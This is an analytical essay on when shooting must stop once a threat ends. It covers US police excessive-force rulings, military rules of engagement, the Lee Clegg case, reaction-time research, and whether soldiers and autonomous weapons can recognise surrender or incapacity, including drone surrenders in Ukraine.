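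The Supreme Court case *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014) began in 2004, when police in West Memphis, Arkansas, stopped Donald Rickard because one of his car's headlights was out. He sped off, and the chase lasted more than five minutes, at speeds that passed 100 miles an hour. A collision brought his car almost to a standstill against a police cruiser. Less than three seconds later he was trying to drive off again, and an officer fired three shots. Rickard reversed, turned and escaped down another street while two other officers fired twelve more shots. He and his passenger, Kelly Allen, died.

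The Supreme Court held that the officers had acted lawfully, because officers who are justified in shooting to end a severe threat "need not stop shooting until the threat has ended". Rickard never gave up trying to flee during the ten seconds of firing, and his car was a recovering threat, since it had nearly stopped and then moved again. The Court added that it would have been a different case if the officers had started a second round of shots after the first had clearly incapacitated Rickard and ended any threat of flight, or if he had clearly given himself up.

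This rule has little in common with proportionality in war, as the Court's treatment of Allen shows. An officer attacking a military target would have had to weigh the harm to a civilian passenger but not to the fighter driving. In the suit brought by Rickard's daughter, the Court considered the force used against Rickard and refused to count Allen's presence in his favour, though it noted that the risk to Allen would be central to a suit on her own behalf.

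Three years later, in *Zion v. County of Orange* (2017), the Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the kind of case that the Supreme Court had considered only as a hypothetical. In California, Connor Zion, who had suffered several seizures, cut his mother and his roommate with a kitchen knife and then stabbed a deputy in the arms. A second deputy, Michael Higgins, shot at him nine times from about fifteen feet. After Zion fell, Higgins ran up to him, fired nine more rounds from about four feet, paused, and then stamped on his head three times.

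Zion's mother did not challenge the first nine shots. The Ninth Circuit considered the next nine separately and ruled that a jury could find them excessive. The judges thought a jury could conclude that Higgins should have kept his gun on Zion and fired only if Zion tried to attack or flee. They reached this view even though the video showed Zion still moving and Higgins could not rule out that he was bluffing or only briefly subdued. They wrote that "terminating a threat doesn't necessarily mean terminating the suspect". They did not find Higgins liable, and they accepted that a jury might instead find the second volley justified and condemn only the stamping.

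Although *Zion* divides a shooting into parts, a court judging a later part must still consider everything relevant that led up to it, under the Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and shot him two seconds later. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds, in which Felix was plainly in danger. The Supreme Court rejected that approach because earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or innocent. It did not decide whether an officer's role in creating the danger should count against him.

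When a man on the ground twitches his arm, an officer has more reason to fear the movement if the man has just tried to kill someone, but more reason to think it is a reaction to pain if the officer has just watched four bullets hit the man.

Both considerations came up in the Ninth Circuit's *Estate of Hernandez v. City of Los Angeles* (2025). In April 2020 Daniel Hernandez climbed out of a crashed truck with a box cutter and walked towards Officer Toni McBride, ignoring her orders to stop and drop it. She fired six shots in three pairs over about 6.2 seconds. The first pair, fired from about 36 feet away, knocked him down. He started to push himself up, and the second pair put him on his back. She fired the third pair 1.4 seconds later, as he rolled away from her, and the last bullet killed him.

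All eleven judges accepted the first four shots as reasonable. Seven thought a jury could find the last two unreasonable. The court also voted six to five to deny McBride qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they have broken clearly established law. The majority said *Zion* had already established that officers must reassess before firing again at a wounded suspect who has fallen and shows no sign of getting up.

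The judges disagreed about what the video showed. The majority saw Hernandez curled up with his knees to his chest and thought his movements might have been convulsions. Judge Ryan Nelson, dissenting, saw an armed man getting onto his forearm to rise again. The shots within the first two pairs were 0.73 seconds apart, and nobody thought that McBride had to reassess during those gaps. The gap before the third pair was only 0.63 seconds longer, and Nelson did not believe that a duty to reassess could arise in that extra time.

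The Ninth Circuit majority warned that if rapid fire excused an officer from reassessing, officers would have a reason to shoot faster. Nelson replied that a court which treats every pause as a fresh decision gives them a reason never to pause. He has a point if the duty to reassess depends on the pause itself. It is better to make it depend on a visible change in the suspect, and Nelson came close to accepting this when he wrote that officers must stop once a reasonable officer would see that the suspect is clearly incapacitated. He and the majority still disagreed about how clear the change had to be and how quickly a person could notice it. An automatic gun could examine its target between any two shots, so its designer could not use slow human reactions as an excuse, but would still need a test for when the threat had ended.

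McBride's department reached a firmer conclusion than the judges. Its policy allowed lethal force only when necessary to defend against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, which is close to the law-enforcement rule in the table. The city's police commissioners found that her last two shots violated the policy because Hernandez had not moved into a position from which he could resume his advance.

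The city asked the Supreme Court to intervene. It argued that the appeals court had artificially cut a six-second event into segments and so adopted a more extreme version of the rule that *Barnes* rejected, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Estate of Hernandez*. That argument is not persuasive, because a court can treat the last two shots as a separate decision and still consider everything the officer had seen before them. The majority did this when it noted that McBride had already knocked Hernandez down twice. On 22 June 2026 the justices declined to hear the case, although the Supreme Court's docket for *City of Los Angeles v. Estate of Daniel Hernandez* (2025) records that Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have taken it. Savage's *SCOTUS declines to block use of force lawsuit against former LAPD officer* reported that the justices gave no reasons, so the refusal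 does not endorse the ruling, but it allows a jury to decide the case.

Neither Ninth Circuit case settles what an officer may do about the man in the alley, because Zion and Hernandez had blades. Hernandez would have had to stand up and cross 36 feet of road to hurt McBride, whereas a man with a rifle beside him can kill from where he lies. In *Zion*, the court said the duty to reassess is especially strong when the weapon is a knife, which implies that the duty is weaker for a gun but does not disappear. The court left a jury to decide where Zion's knife was by then, whether he could have reached it, and what Higgins believed about it.

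## How rules of engagement tell soldiers when to stop

The Los Angeles police commissioners used their department's written policy to judge Toni McBride's last two shots. For soldiers, the rough equivalent is the rules of engagement, which have to put the law on incapacity, surrender and self-defence into orders that a nineteen-year-old can remember under fire.

### From law to orders

The American *Operational Law Handbook* gives rules of engagement three purposes: to pass on guidance about force from the president, the defence secretary and subordinate commanders, to control the change from peacetime to combat, and to help staffs plan. The rules matter most when a unit cannot ask its superiors what to do, which is nearly always the case when a soldier must decide whether to fire a second shot.

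The US standing rules released so far date from June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) published a censored copy after a freedom of information request. The core text is unclassified because American officers use it to work out common rules with allies, but much of the rest is blacked out.

The standing rules let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has reserved or restricted it. For a particular mission, commanders add "supplemental measures". Some need the defence secretary's approval, while others let commanders at any level limit the use of force. A commander who tightens rules that the secretary has approved must report the change.

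Countries that write their own rules of engagement can start from the Sanremo handbook by Cole and colleagues. Dennis Mandsager, a professor at the US Naval War College, began the three-year project that produced it. He wanted a common reference that any country could use for training or operations. The drafters drew on workshops and multinational exercises.

Ordinary soldiers rarely see the full rules. They get a short version, often on a pocket card, so a few words may be all the written guidance they have about when to stop.

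### Authority that ends with the threat

Under the American standing rules, troops may use force in self-defence while the opposing force "continues to commit hostile acts or exhibit hostile intent". Once the other side is neither attacking nor threatening to attack, the authority to fire ends, even if no one has ordered a ceasefire. Soldiers may likewise chase their attackers and fire on them only if the attackers are still fighting or threatening to fight.

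A separate clause covers proportionality in the self-defence sense. The response may be heavier than the attack, so a patrol under rifle fire may reply with a machine gun. The "nature, duration and scope" of the force should not exceed what is required, and the limit on duration is the one that restricts follow-up attacks. But the force should also be enough "to respond decisively", which a frightened soldier could take as a reason to keep firing a little longer.

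The definitions also push the stopping point later. Hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, but under the rules "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. This makes sense before a first shot, because a ship's captain who waits for the enemy to launch a missile may have waited too long, but it is less helpful afterwards. Suppose three men fire on a convoy from a pickup truck, then drive away with their weapons. The convoy may pursue them if they are heading for the next bend to attack again, because they are still showing hostile intent. If they are going home, the authority to shoot has ended, but the truck looks the same from behind in either case.

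Force used to obstruct a unit's mission also counts as a hostile act. These rules are therefore broader than ordinary self-defence, because a threat can continue after the danger to life has ended.

The released text contains almost no guidance on recognising when hostile intent has ended. According to the section on naval operations, no list of actions can define hostile intent in every case. The section then gives some examples, but the censors removed nearly all of them. One surviving line, on aircraft that can carry missiles, is cut off just before the criteria. The removed passages may contain useful guidance for commanders, but the released text leaves the decision to their "best judgment".

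When time permits, troops should warn an attacker and give him a chance to withdraw or stop, which lets him show that the threat is over. A unit commander can also limit his soldiers' individual self-defence, so a soldier who believes a fallen man is still dangerous may be under orders to hold his fire.

### Authority that ends when the enemy is out of the fight

Troops may attack a declared hostile force without waiting for a threat. The public part of the standing rules has no separate wording, such as "continues", to set when these attacks must stop. The limit comes from a general requirement elsewhere in the document to comply with the law of armed conflict, which protects anyone who is hors de combat. Soldiers have to remember this protection from their training.

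If the men in the pickup belong to a declared hostile force, the convoy may keep firing as they drive away, wherever they are going, and must spare only those who are hors de combat. The soldiers must correctly identify the men as members of that force, but they no longer have to guess what the driver intends.

McEvoy (1986), an army legal officer, circulated for comment a draft chapter of the British *Manual of Military Law*. The draft contrasted the two kinds of authority using the example of a soldier guarding an important site. If armed saboteurs threaten the site in peacetime, he may use only the force that domestic law allows, which sometimes includes lethal force. If enemy troops attack the same site during an invasion, he may shoot any of them who is not hors de combat, without considering the circumstances further. According to the draft, the Ministry of Defence had to settle which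 law applied before it could write the rules of engagement.

That decision is not always obvious to the troops. American infantrymen in Afghanistan were at war, yet their rules often required them to see a hostile act or hostile intent before firing. In a law review article, *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Gary Corn, an American army colonel, questioned the use of self-defence as a basis for attacking and called for changes to the standing rules on force.

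The authority can also change during a single engagement. A patrol might shoot an unidentified gunman in self-defence and then recognise him as a member of a declared hostile force. The patrol may now attack him even if he is wounded and limping away, as long as he can still fight.

### American changes in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased limits on air strikes and special operations raids outside conventional war zones and widened the range of people commanders could target. In September he told senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

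As publicly described, these changes concern whom American forces may attack, who must approve attacks and how aggressively they should fight. They leave in place the condition that troops may use force in self-defence only while the threat continues, and no defence secretary can lawfully remove the protection of people who are hors de combat. But mission orders are mostly secret, so outsiders might not learn of a change to a particular unit's rules.

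A wider target list can still affect when soldiers stop. If officials declare more groups hostile, soldiers may lawfully keep attacking members of those groups after an immediate threat has ended, even though neither rule's wording has changed.

The same applies to the boat strikes, where the administration treated suspected smugglers as fighters. As publicly described, the revised guidance of August 2026 does not cover survivors, but the older standing rules do cover people in distress at sea. Under an appendix in the Department of Defense release, commanders "will rescue and provide humanitarian assistance" to shipwrecked foreigners. The appendix governs operations in which American forces may take control of foreign nationals, so the administration could argue that it did not apply to a missile strike. Even so, the rescue rule is hard to reconcile with the decision to fire again on 2 September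 2025.

### The Yellow Card

British soldiers in Northern Ireland carried their instructions for opening fire on a "Yellow Card". The army revised it four times between September 1969 and November 1971 and twice more in 1972, with approval at Cabinet level, according to The Irish Times' *‘Yellow Card’ revised six times between 1969 and 1972*.

The card was classified, but Andrew Robathan, a Conservative MP and former soldier, read parts aloud in a Commons debate on 1 February 1995 (Hansard, 1995). Soldiers had to use the minimum force necessary and treat firearms as a last resort. They could open fire on someone who was endangering life, or about to, if there was no other way to prevent the danger. They could fire only aimed shots, and "no more rounds than are necessary". Two weeks later the government refused to publish the current wording, saying that such documents were not publicly available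 (Hansard, 1995).

A rule that limits force to what is "necessary" sets a stopping point only if it also states what the force is for. Firearms rules put before the Commons in March 1991 allowed no more rounds than were necessary "to prevent the danger" (Hansard, 1991). Under that wording, a soldier must stop firing when the danger ends. If the purpose is to arrest someone, shooting can seem necessary for longer, because a man running away may be harmless but still need to be caught.

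According to Hansard, Northern Ireland's Standing Advisory Commission on Human Rights noted that the Yellow Card expressly permitted lethal force to arrest someone who had just killed or injured a person. United Nations principles allowed such force only if the person still posed a threat. Under the card, a soldier who saw a gunman kill someone, drop his weapon and run could therefore have kept firing, but the UN principles would have required him to stop.

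Another passage of the card let soldiers fire at a driver who was deliberately driving at someone if they could not stop him in any other way. Head recounts in a book on military accountability that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said a literal reading could also justify shooting at a car that had injured someone, however slightly. Nicholas Soames, the armed forces minister, told the Commons that the drafters had never intended this and that the army had issued further written guidance.

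Soames also said that the card had no legal status. It was a summary of guidance and could not give a soldier rights that the law did not. Some MPs wanted a soldier's reasonable belief that he was following the card to be a complete defence in court. The government disagreed, because it wanted soldiers to remain under the same criminal law as everyone else unless there was a clear need for additional powers. David Trimble, a Unionist MP, added that the law already allowed more than the card in places, so a soldier could break the card's rules without committing a crime.

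Even clear rules of engagement may have little effect if soldiers are trained to act differently. In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three IRA members who they suspected could set off a car bomb by remote control. Their orders, reproduced in *McCann and Others v. The United Kingdom*, forbade "more force than is necessary in order to protect life". The three were unarmed and had no detonator. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1995, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated their right to life, mainly because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. The judges also criticised the soldiers' training, which had taught them to keep firing until a suspect was dead.

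The soldiers could have thought they were obeying their orders, since a wounded bomber might still press a button. The draft that McEvoy circulated two years earlier had described a very similar case, in which a terrorist tries to surrender but may have a concealed weapon or an electronic trigger in his pocket. There was no court ruling to rely on, so the draft could say only that the soldier "must judge what is reasonable in the circumstances".

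### Four shots on the Glen Road

On the night of 30 September 1990, sixteen paratroopers and a police officer were patrolling west Belfast, partly to deal with joyriders, local teenagers who stole cars and drove them recklessly. McKittrick (1998) describes how a stolen car appeared on the dark road and the soldiers opened fire, in *The split second on a dark night that determines whether Clegg murdered*. They killed the driver, Martin Peake, 17, and fatally injured Karen Reilly, 18, who was in the back seat. A third teenager survived. Nineteen bullets hit the car, according to The Irish Times' *Clegg gets retrial as court rules conviction unsafe*.

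One of the soldiers, Private Lee Clegg, fired four shots. He said that the first three went through the windscreen as the car came towards the patrol and the fourth into its side as it passed, and that he believed the car was endangering another soldier, Private Aindow. *Shooting of joyrider by soldier was murder* (Magrath, 1995) reports that the trial judge, who sat without a jury, accepted that Clegg had fired the first three shots in defence of himself or Aindow, but concluded from the scientific evidence that the fourth had hit Reilly in the back after the car had gone past. In June 1993 the judge convicted Clegg of murder and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

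Julian Brazier, the MP who opened the Commons debate, put the interval between the third and fourth shots at about half a second. In that time a car at 40 miles an hour covers about nine metres, roughly twice its length. The danger could have ended between the two shots, even though Clegg had almost no time to notice.

The soldiers' conduct afterwards made their account harder to believe. The police officer first supported it, then testified that the car had not hit or endangered anyone. He said the soldiers had stamped on a colleague's leg to fake an injury. The trial judge accepted that someone had faked Aindow's injury, and convicted Aindow of perverting the course of justice. He cleared Clegg of that charge, according to the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' brief *The case of Private Lee Clegg* (1995).

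Clegg's lawyers also argued on appeal that he might have fired to arrest the driver. The Northern Ireland Court of Appeal rejected this in 1994. There was no evidence that Clegg thought the driver was a terrorist, and the judges thought that killing a joyrider to arrest him was "grossly disproportionate to the mischief to be averted".

When Clegg's case reached the House of Lords, the judges had to decide only whether a soldier who kills with excessive force in self-defence is guilty of murder or manslaughter. On 19 January 1995 they unanimously decided it was murder, because self-defence either succeeds completely or fails, and only Parliament could create a partial defence. Magrath reports that Lord Lloyd observed that most people who use force can choose how much to use, but Clegg could only fire a high-velocity rifle or do nothing. For such a soldier, using "minimum force" mostly means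 choosing when to start firing and when to stop.

The ruling angered many in Britain, and about a million people signed petitions for Clegg's release. Trimble told the Commons that it was unrealistic to analyse a burst of fire in a cold courtroom. Joe Hendron, whose constituency included the Glen Road, feared that releasing Clegg as a political gesture would create separate rules for soldiers and for local citizens. The authorities released Clegg on licence in July 1995.

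His lawyers then challenged the forensic evidence. In a letter to the Home Secretary, the Northern Ireland Office (1997) explained that the conviction had depended on whether the fatal bullet came through the back or the side of the car, and that new evidence from ballistics and pathology experts had raised enough doubt to justify another appeal. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1998 and ordered a retrial.

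At the first trial, the defence had accepted that the bullet in Reilly's body came from Clegg's rifle. According to RTÉ's *Lee Clegg acquitted of murder the second time around*, the retrial judge, Mr Justice Kerr, thought Clegg had very probably fired the fatal shot but could not be certain, so he acquitted Clegg of murder in March 1999.

But Kerr did not accept Clegg's version. He found that the car was at least 57 feet away when Clegg decided to fire, so it could not yet have hit Aindow. According to The Irish Times' *‘Untruthful’ Clegg acquitted of murder*, Kerr was "fully convinced" that Clegg had also fired after the car when it no longer endangered anyone, and convicted him of attempting to wound Peake.

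Three appeal judges overturned that conviction in January 2000 because they thought the evidence too weak. The Irish Times' *Clegg cleared of any criminal act arising out of killing of teenagers* quotes their reminder that "suspicions, however strong, cannot be accepted as proof". The prosecution had failed to prove that Clegg shot at the back of the car, which is a more accurate description of the outcome than his solicitor's claim that the judgment had finally decided the question in his favour.

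According to *Clegg's battle to clear his name reaches final stage* (Shoesmith, 1999), thirteen judges had heard the case by the time Clegg was acquitted in 1999. The main factual dispute was where the car was when he fired his last shot. Both trial judges thought he had fired after the danger had passed, but they disagreed about whether his bullet had killed Reilly. The final appeal judges did not think the evidence proved even that he had fired after the car had passed.

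These courts applied the criminal standard of proof, so Clegg might have been able to tell where the car was despite their doubts, and a soldier deciding whether to fire does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the judges had laboratory tests, witnesses and more than nine years to establish what happened, and they still disagreed. The Yellow Card's ambiguous passage about injuries needed correcting, but clearer wording would not have enabled a soldier to tell, in the dark and within half a second, that the car had already passed.

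## Seeing incapacity and surrender from a distance

The judges in Lee Clegg's case disagreed about where a car was, which a well-placed camera could have settled. It is often harder to see whether a fallen fighter is out of the fight, because an attacker has to look for two very different things: incapacity, which is a physical condition, and surrender, which is a message that one person has to send and another has to receive and believe.

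Unlike an unconscious man, one who wants to surrender can try to signal it, but he may be unable to make the signal, or the attacker may not see it. He may be pinned behind a wall or have a broken arm, or smoke may hide his hands. The attacker may also see the gesture but not recognize it as surrender. Admiral Bradley, for example, reportedly did not perceive two shipwrecked men's waving as a "two-arm surrender".

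### Signs and false signs

Most of the signs that an attacker can observe have at least one other explanation.

| What the attacker sees | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A man falls suddenly | Incapacity | He may have dived for cover |
| He lies still | Incapacity | He may be hiding, playing dead or taking aim |
| Blood on his clothes | Incapacity | The wound may be slight, or the blood someone else's |
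| His rifle is on the ground | Incapacity or surrender | He may have a grenade or a pistol |
| He raises empty hands | Surrender | He may be luring the attacker into the open |
| He walks unarmed towards the attacker's lines | Surrender | He may be lost, or carrying a hidden bomb |
| A tank's turret points backwards, with its hatches open and its crew outside | Surrender | The crew may be making repairs |

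Harmless people can look dangerous too. A man with a head wound, for example, may thrash about.

In the conference paper *Shooting Dynamics* (2010), the American shooting analyst Jason warned that falling is not a reliable sign that a threat has ended. A collapse can look like a deliberate move to the ground, and even a mortally wounded person may fire a few shots after falling. The shooter may not know whether he has hit anyone. According to a Police1 article on Jason's research, *“Excessive” shots and falling assailants*, a bullet does not noticeably push the body, and clothing can hide the hole.

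Some false signs are deliberate. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law protects him or someone else, and then betraying that trust. The treaty's examples include feigned surrender and feigned wounds. A man who plays dead until a patrol has passed and then crawls home does not break this rule, but he does break it if he waits for a medic to bend over him and then shoots the medic. The shooting also gives the patrol a reason to distrust the next man they find lying still.

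### How long people take to stop shooting

A shooter who sees a clear sign still needs time to react. The Force Science Institute, a private American company that trains police and supplies expert witnesses, tested 102 experienced officers in Arizona. According to Police1's *Can cops really avoid ‘extra’ shots?*, each officer faced a board of coloured lights and held a training pistol that could not fire but recorded every trigger pull. In the simplest test, officers began a single pull an average of 0.25 seconds after a green light came on.

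In the stopping test, officers pulled the trigger repeatedly while a light was on and tried to stop the instant it went out, which some managed to do. On average, officers completed one extra pull and began another that would probably have fired a second round. The slowest completed six extra pulls.

Jason tested 32 officers, who stood five feet from a target with their own pistols. They drew at a buzzer, fired as fast as they could and tried to stop when two spotlights came on. Sixty-nine per cent fired at least one extra round, including 17 per cent who fired two and 8 per cent who fired three. The average was about one extra round per officer.

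The two experiments therefore suggest that an officer fires one or two extra rounds after an obvious signal to stop. The Force Science researchers also wrote that an officer who took 0.56 seconds to react to a stop signal could fire three or four. But 0.56 seconds was the average time officers took to start shooting in a different test, in which they first had to check that all three bulbs in a cluster were lit. Jason assumes that an average officer fires four shots in 1.1 seconds, and at that rate an officer would fire about two in 0.56 seconds.

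Jason reached an even higher total by timing falls. Five volunteers dropped onto a mat 35 times, taking an average of 1.1 seconds. He counted at least one shot before the fall, four during it and one as the body landed, and concluded that one officer could reasonably fire six shots and three officers eighteen. This assumes that officers may keep firing throughout the fall, which is the point a court would have to decide. Jason also cites estimates that the brain needs about 0.3 seconds to evaluate a signal and at least 0.16 seconds to cancel a movement. An officer who recognised the collapse as soon as it began could therefore stop firing before the fall was half over.

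A delay of about half a second could explain a shot like Clegg's fourth, which came roughly that long after his third. It is a poor explanation for the last two shots in the Hernandez case, which Officer McBride fired 1.4 seconds after the previous pair. However, recognising that a man is incapacitated takes longer than noticing that a light has gone out.

These experiments have weaknesses. *What Litigators Need to Know about the ‘Science’ Behind Police-Use-of Force Expertise* (Alpert, Adams and Stoughton, 2026) reproduces an appraisal that found the Force Science Institute's published work not rigorous enough for American courts. Police1 calls the journal that carried the 102-officer study peer-reviewed, but the appraisal calls it a non-scientific professional publication. Jason worked independently but had taken the institute's certification course. The delay is well established, since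 it agrees with general reaction-time research, but the number of extra rounds fired in a real gunfight is much less certain. Both sets of researchers expect fear to increase that number.

*The Killing Cascade*, an analysis of 3,715 police shootings in Texas and California, found that each additional officer who fired raised the risk of death by about three percentage points. Nearly half of that increase came from the larger number of wounds. The pattern is consistent with officers firing because they hear others fire, which could also happen in an infantry patrol.

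### Why people do not wait, and how often they are wrong

At close range, waiting for a clearer sign can be fatal. *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 24 participants, most of them police officers with tactical experience, faced students playing armed suspects ten feet away. Both sides had pistols that fired wax bullets. The officers were already aiming, while the suspects pointed their guns at the floor or at their own heads. Suspects who decided to shoot fired an average of 0.38 seconds after starting to move, and the officers fired after 0.39 seconds. The officers shot first in only 39 per cent of the 159 usable exchanges.

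One in five suspects were told to surrender instead, so that the officers would have to judge each movement before firing. The researchers did not score those exchanges, so the experiment does not show how often officers shot someone who was giving up.

Other studies did measure mistaken shots. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 trainees each faced three role players, two of them unarmed and ready to obey any command. Seven trainees shot someone unarmed. Six shot the unarmed person who behaved aggressively and two shot the passive one, including one trainee who shot both. In a realistic police scenario in *A Reasonable Officer*, about a fifth of the officers shot a bystander who suddenly raised a phone while saying that he or she was filming.

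Neither study involved a wounded person on the ground, and both used scenarios designed to confuse participants. Their error rates cannot be applied to a battlefield, but they show that trained people with a clear view make this kind of mistake fairly often.

### Sparrow's argument about intention

The philosopher Sparrow (2015) argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that surrender would remain a problem for autonomous weapons even if they could reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A machine can identify a soldier by classifying an object, but to recognise surrender it has to work out what the soldier is doing, such as dropping a rifle, leaving cover or raising his hands.

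It also has to interpret those actions. The accepted signals differ between countries and kinds of unit, and the two sides in a war may not share conventions. Sparrow concluded that recognising surrender is fundamentally a matter of recognising three intentions. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under enemy control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that failing to see it would be negligent or unreasonable.

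Sparrow accepts that soldiers may attack people who appear to be surrendering if the soldiers can reasonably conclude that the surrender is a trick, so a machine would also have to tell whether people really intended to surrender. If it could not, enemy troops could raise their hands whenever it approached and start fighting again once it had gone. A machine might detect that a unit had opened fire straight after a false surrender, but deciding what to do when the same unit raised its hands again would be much harder.

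Sparrow notes that soldiers might surrender to a machine that cannot take prisoners, with no enemy troops near enough to collect them. He thinks that after a reasonable time they would be entitled to pick up their weapons and rejoin the war. Each side might then start to see every surrender to a machine as a trick.

Sparrow's case is strongest on feigned surrender and weaker on ordinary surrender, because Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and human soldiers can't see the intention either. A weapon that held fire at every clear expression of surrender would obey that part of the article without having to judge intentions. Its owners would have to accept the consequences when a surrender was feigned.

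One reply to Sparrow is that armies could agree on uniform surrender signals, and some nearly exist already. Tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle, and Sparrow thought a robot might recognise this. He was also fairly optimistic about the flags and lights that ships use. Infantry in a city or a jungle are the hardest case because they are difficult to see and their gestures depend most on context.

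Another reply is that an unmanned vehicle can wait longer than a person before firing, because nobody is aboard to be hurt. The officers in the experiment by Blair and colleagues had about four-tenths of a second before someone shot at them. A vehicle watching a fallen man can wait until his hand comes out of his jacket.

Waiting works well when a movement's purpose soon becomes clear, but it does not help a machine interpret an unfamiliar gesture, however long it watches. A munition already diving at its target cannot wait, and waiting endangers nearby soldiers who depend on a machine to protect them.

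Sparrow describes three standards for how well a machine must recognize surrender. The lowest, which he associates with the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is to match soldiers as they actually behave. The second is to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check for surrender. The third is to come close to perfection, on the ground that surrendered people have a right not to be attacked and there is no obvious upper limit on how well machines can recognize them. Sparrow does not choose between the three. The choice matters in the case of the bystander with the phone, where a machine that did exactly as well as the officers would meet the lowest standard and still shoot about one such bystander in five.

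### Surrendering to drones and robots in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have repeatedly surrendered to machines while people watched through the cameras. 404 Media describes a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live", which used drones to collect Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender. The armed forces published video instructions. A soldier could arrange a time by text message, wait for the drone and follow it away from the fighting.

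The appointment removes much of the ambiguity that worried Sparrow, because the operator expects a particular man at a particular place and does not have to rely on a gesture alone. This does not help a soldier who decides to surrender during an attack.

More than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian drone units in the winter of 2026, according to Ukraine's defence minister, quoted in *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* (Khomenko, 2026). Operators kept the men in view and guided them until ground troops could take them prisoner. In another case, a drone broadcast a call to lay down weapons, and two captured Russians then persuaded three others hiding nearby to give up. Russian commanders reportedly fired on one of their own men as he tried to surrender, so a surrender signal that the enemy can see can also draw fire from a soldier's own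 side.

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that drones and explosive-carrying ground robots had forced Russian troops in Kharkiv region to surrender. Infantry entered the position only afterwards, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*.

In footage released in January 2026, three Russian soldiers walked up one by one to a robot armed with a machine gun, took off their equipment and lay down. A person probably recognised the surrender, although Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) called the robot autonomous. Khomenko's report says the assault brigade operated it, and Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes a remote operator controlling a more heavily armed robot from the same series.

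In another case, near Huliaipole, Russian soldiers heard a machine gun and surrendered without realising that it belonged to a robot, a Ukrainian training officer told Euromaidan Press (*Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot*, 2026). This is a problem for proposals that soldiers use a special signal to surrender to machines, since they may not know that they are facing one.

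President Zelenskyy announced in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position by themselves and that the soldiers there had surrendered. DroneXL (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified this. Most other accounts also come from Ukrainian units, officials or manufacturers, who have an interest in publicising successes. These accounts show that soldiers can surrender to a remotely operated machine, but they don't show how many died trying to do so.

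### Drone attacks on people who could not fight

Live video has not always stopped drone pilots from attacking wounded soldiers. The UN human rights office confirmed four incidents between September and November 2024 in which pilots used small video-guided drones to kill wounded soldiers, three of them Russian and one Ukrainian. СТВ's *В ООН сообщили, что ВСУ добивали дронами раненых российских солдат*, a Belarusian television report based on a Russian news agency, reported these findings, but its headline mentioned only the Russian victims.

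It is hard to tell from four confirmed incidents how often this happens, because investigators can rarely reach the place or learn what the pilot saw. By early 2026, the UN Human Rights Office had verified that Russian forces had executed 129 Ukrainian prisoners and others hors de combat since February 2022. That total covers all methods of execution and does not show how many died in drone attacks.

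UN monitors have raised a similar concern about civilians. *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that attacks have hit public transport and clearly marked ambulances, even though most short-range drones show their operators potential targets in real time. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (October 2025) concluded that Russian authorities had coordinated actions to drive civilians from their homes, including recurrent drone attacks in front-line areas. Better recognition will not protect civilians from operators who intend to hit them.

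According to Digi24's *Momentul în care, deși era armistițiu, rușii și-au atacat cu drone*, a Ukrainian brigade said it dressed three Russian prisoners in neutral uniforms during a truce in April 2026 and sent them ahead to see whether the enemy would respect an evacuation. The unarmed men set off from the front near Chasiv Yar towards the rear with walking sticks and medical supplies, and Russian drones killed all of them. If the brigade's account is true, the signs of helplessness were about as clear as they could be from the air. The brigade would also have broken the law, because an army may not expose prisoners to combat in this way.

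### What a machine can recognise

In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving platform in natural light. The technology has since improved, and software can now locate a person's joints in ordinary video and estimate whether he is standing, lying down or holding up both arms.

Posture alone does not show that someone is incapacitated. A man lying on his front may be unconscious or aiming a rifle. A machine would need other evidence to tell the difference, such as whether he responds to a warning, but a man playing dead will not respond any more than an unconscious one.

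A machine can also recognise a soldier accurately and still attack the wrong person. Sparrow suggests that a weapon might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This rule might work well for finding soldiers, but it would also fit an unconscious man lying on his rifle, or one who had just put his rifle down at his feet to surrender.

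Existing munitions have a similar limitation. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for targets within about 150 metres, strikes an object if it matches two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. A tank's shape and material do not change when its crew open the hatches and climb out with their hands up, so the shell could still strike the tank while they stand beside it.

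Writers on autonomous weapons often mention the SGR-A1, a sentry gun developed for South Korea's border with the North, because of an old claim that it could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. This is plausible for a fixed gun watching open ground, but the claim does not include an error rate. A buyer would want to know how often the gun missed raised arms at night or in fog, and how it responded to a man who could lift only one. Detecting raised arms, however reliably, would not enable the gun to recognise that an unconscious man is incapacitated, because he cannot raise his arms.

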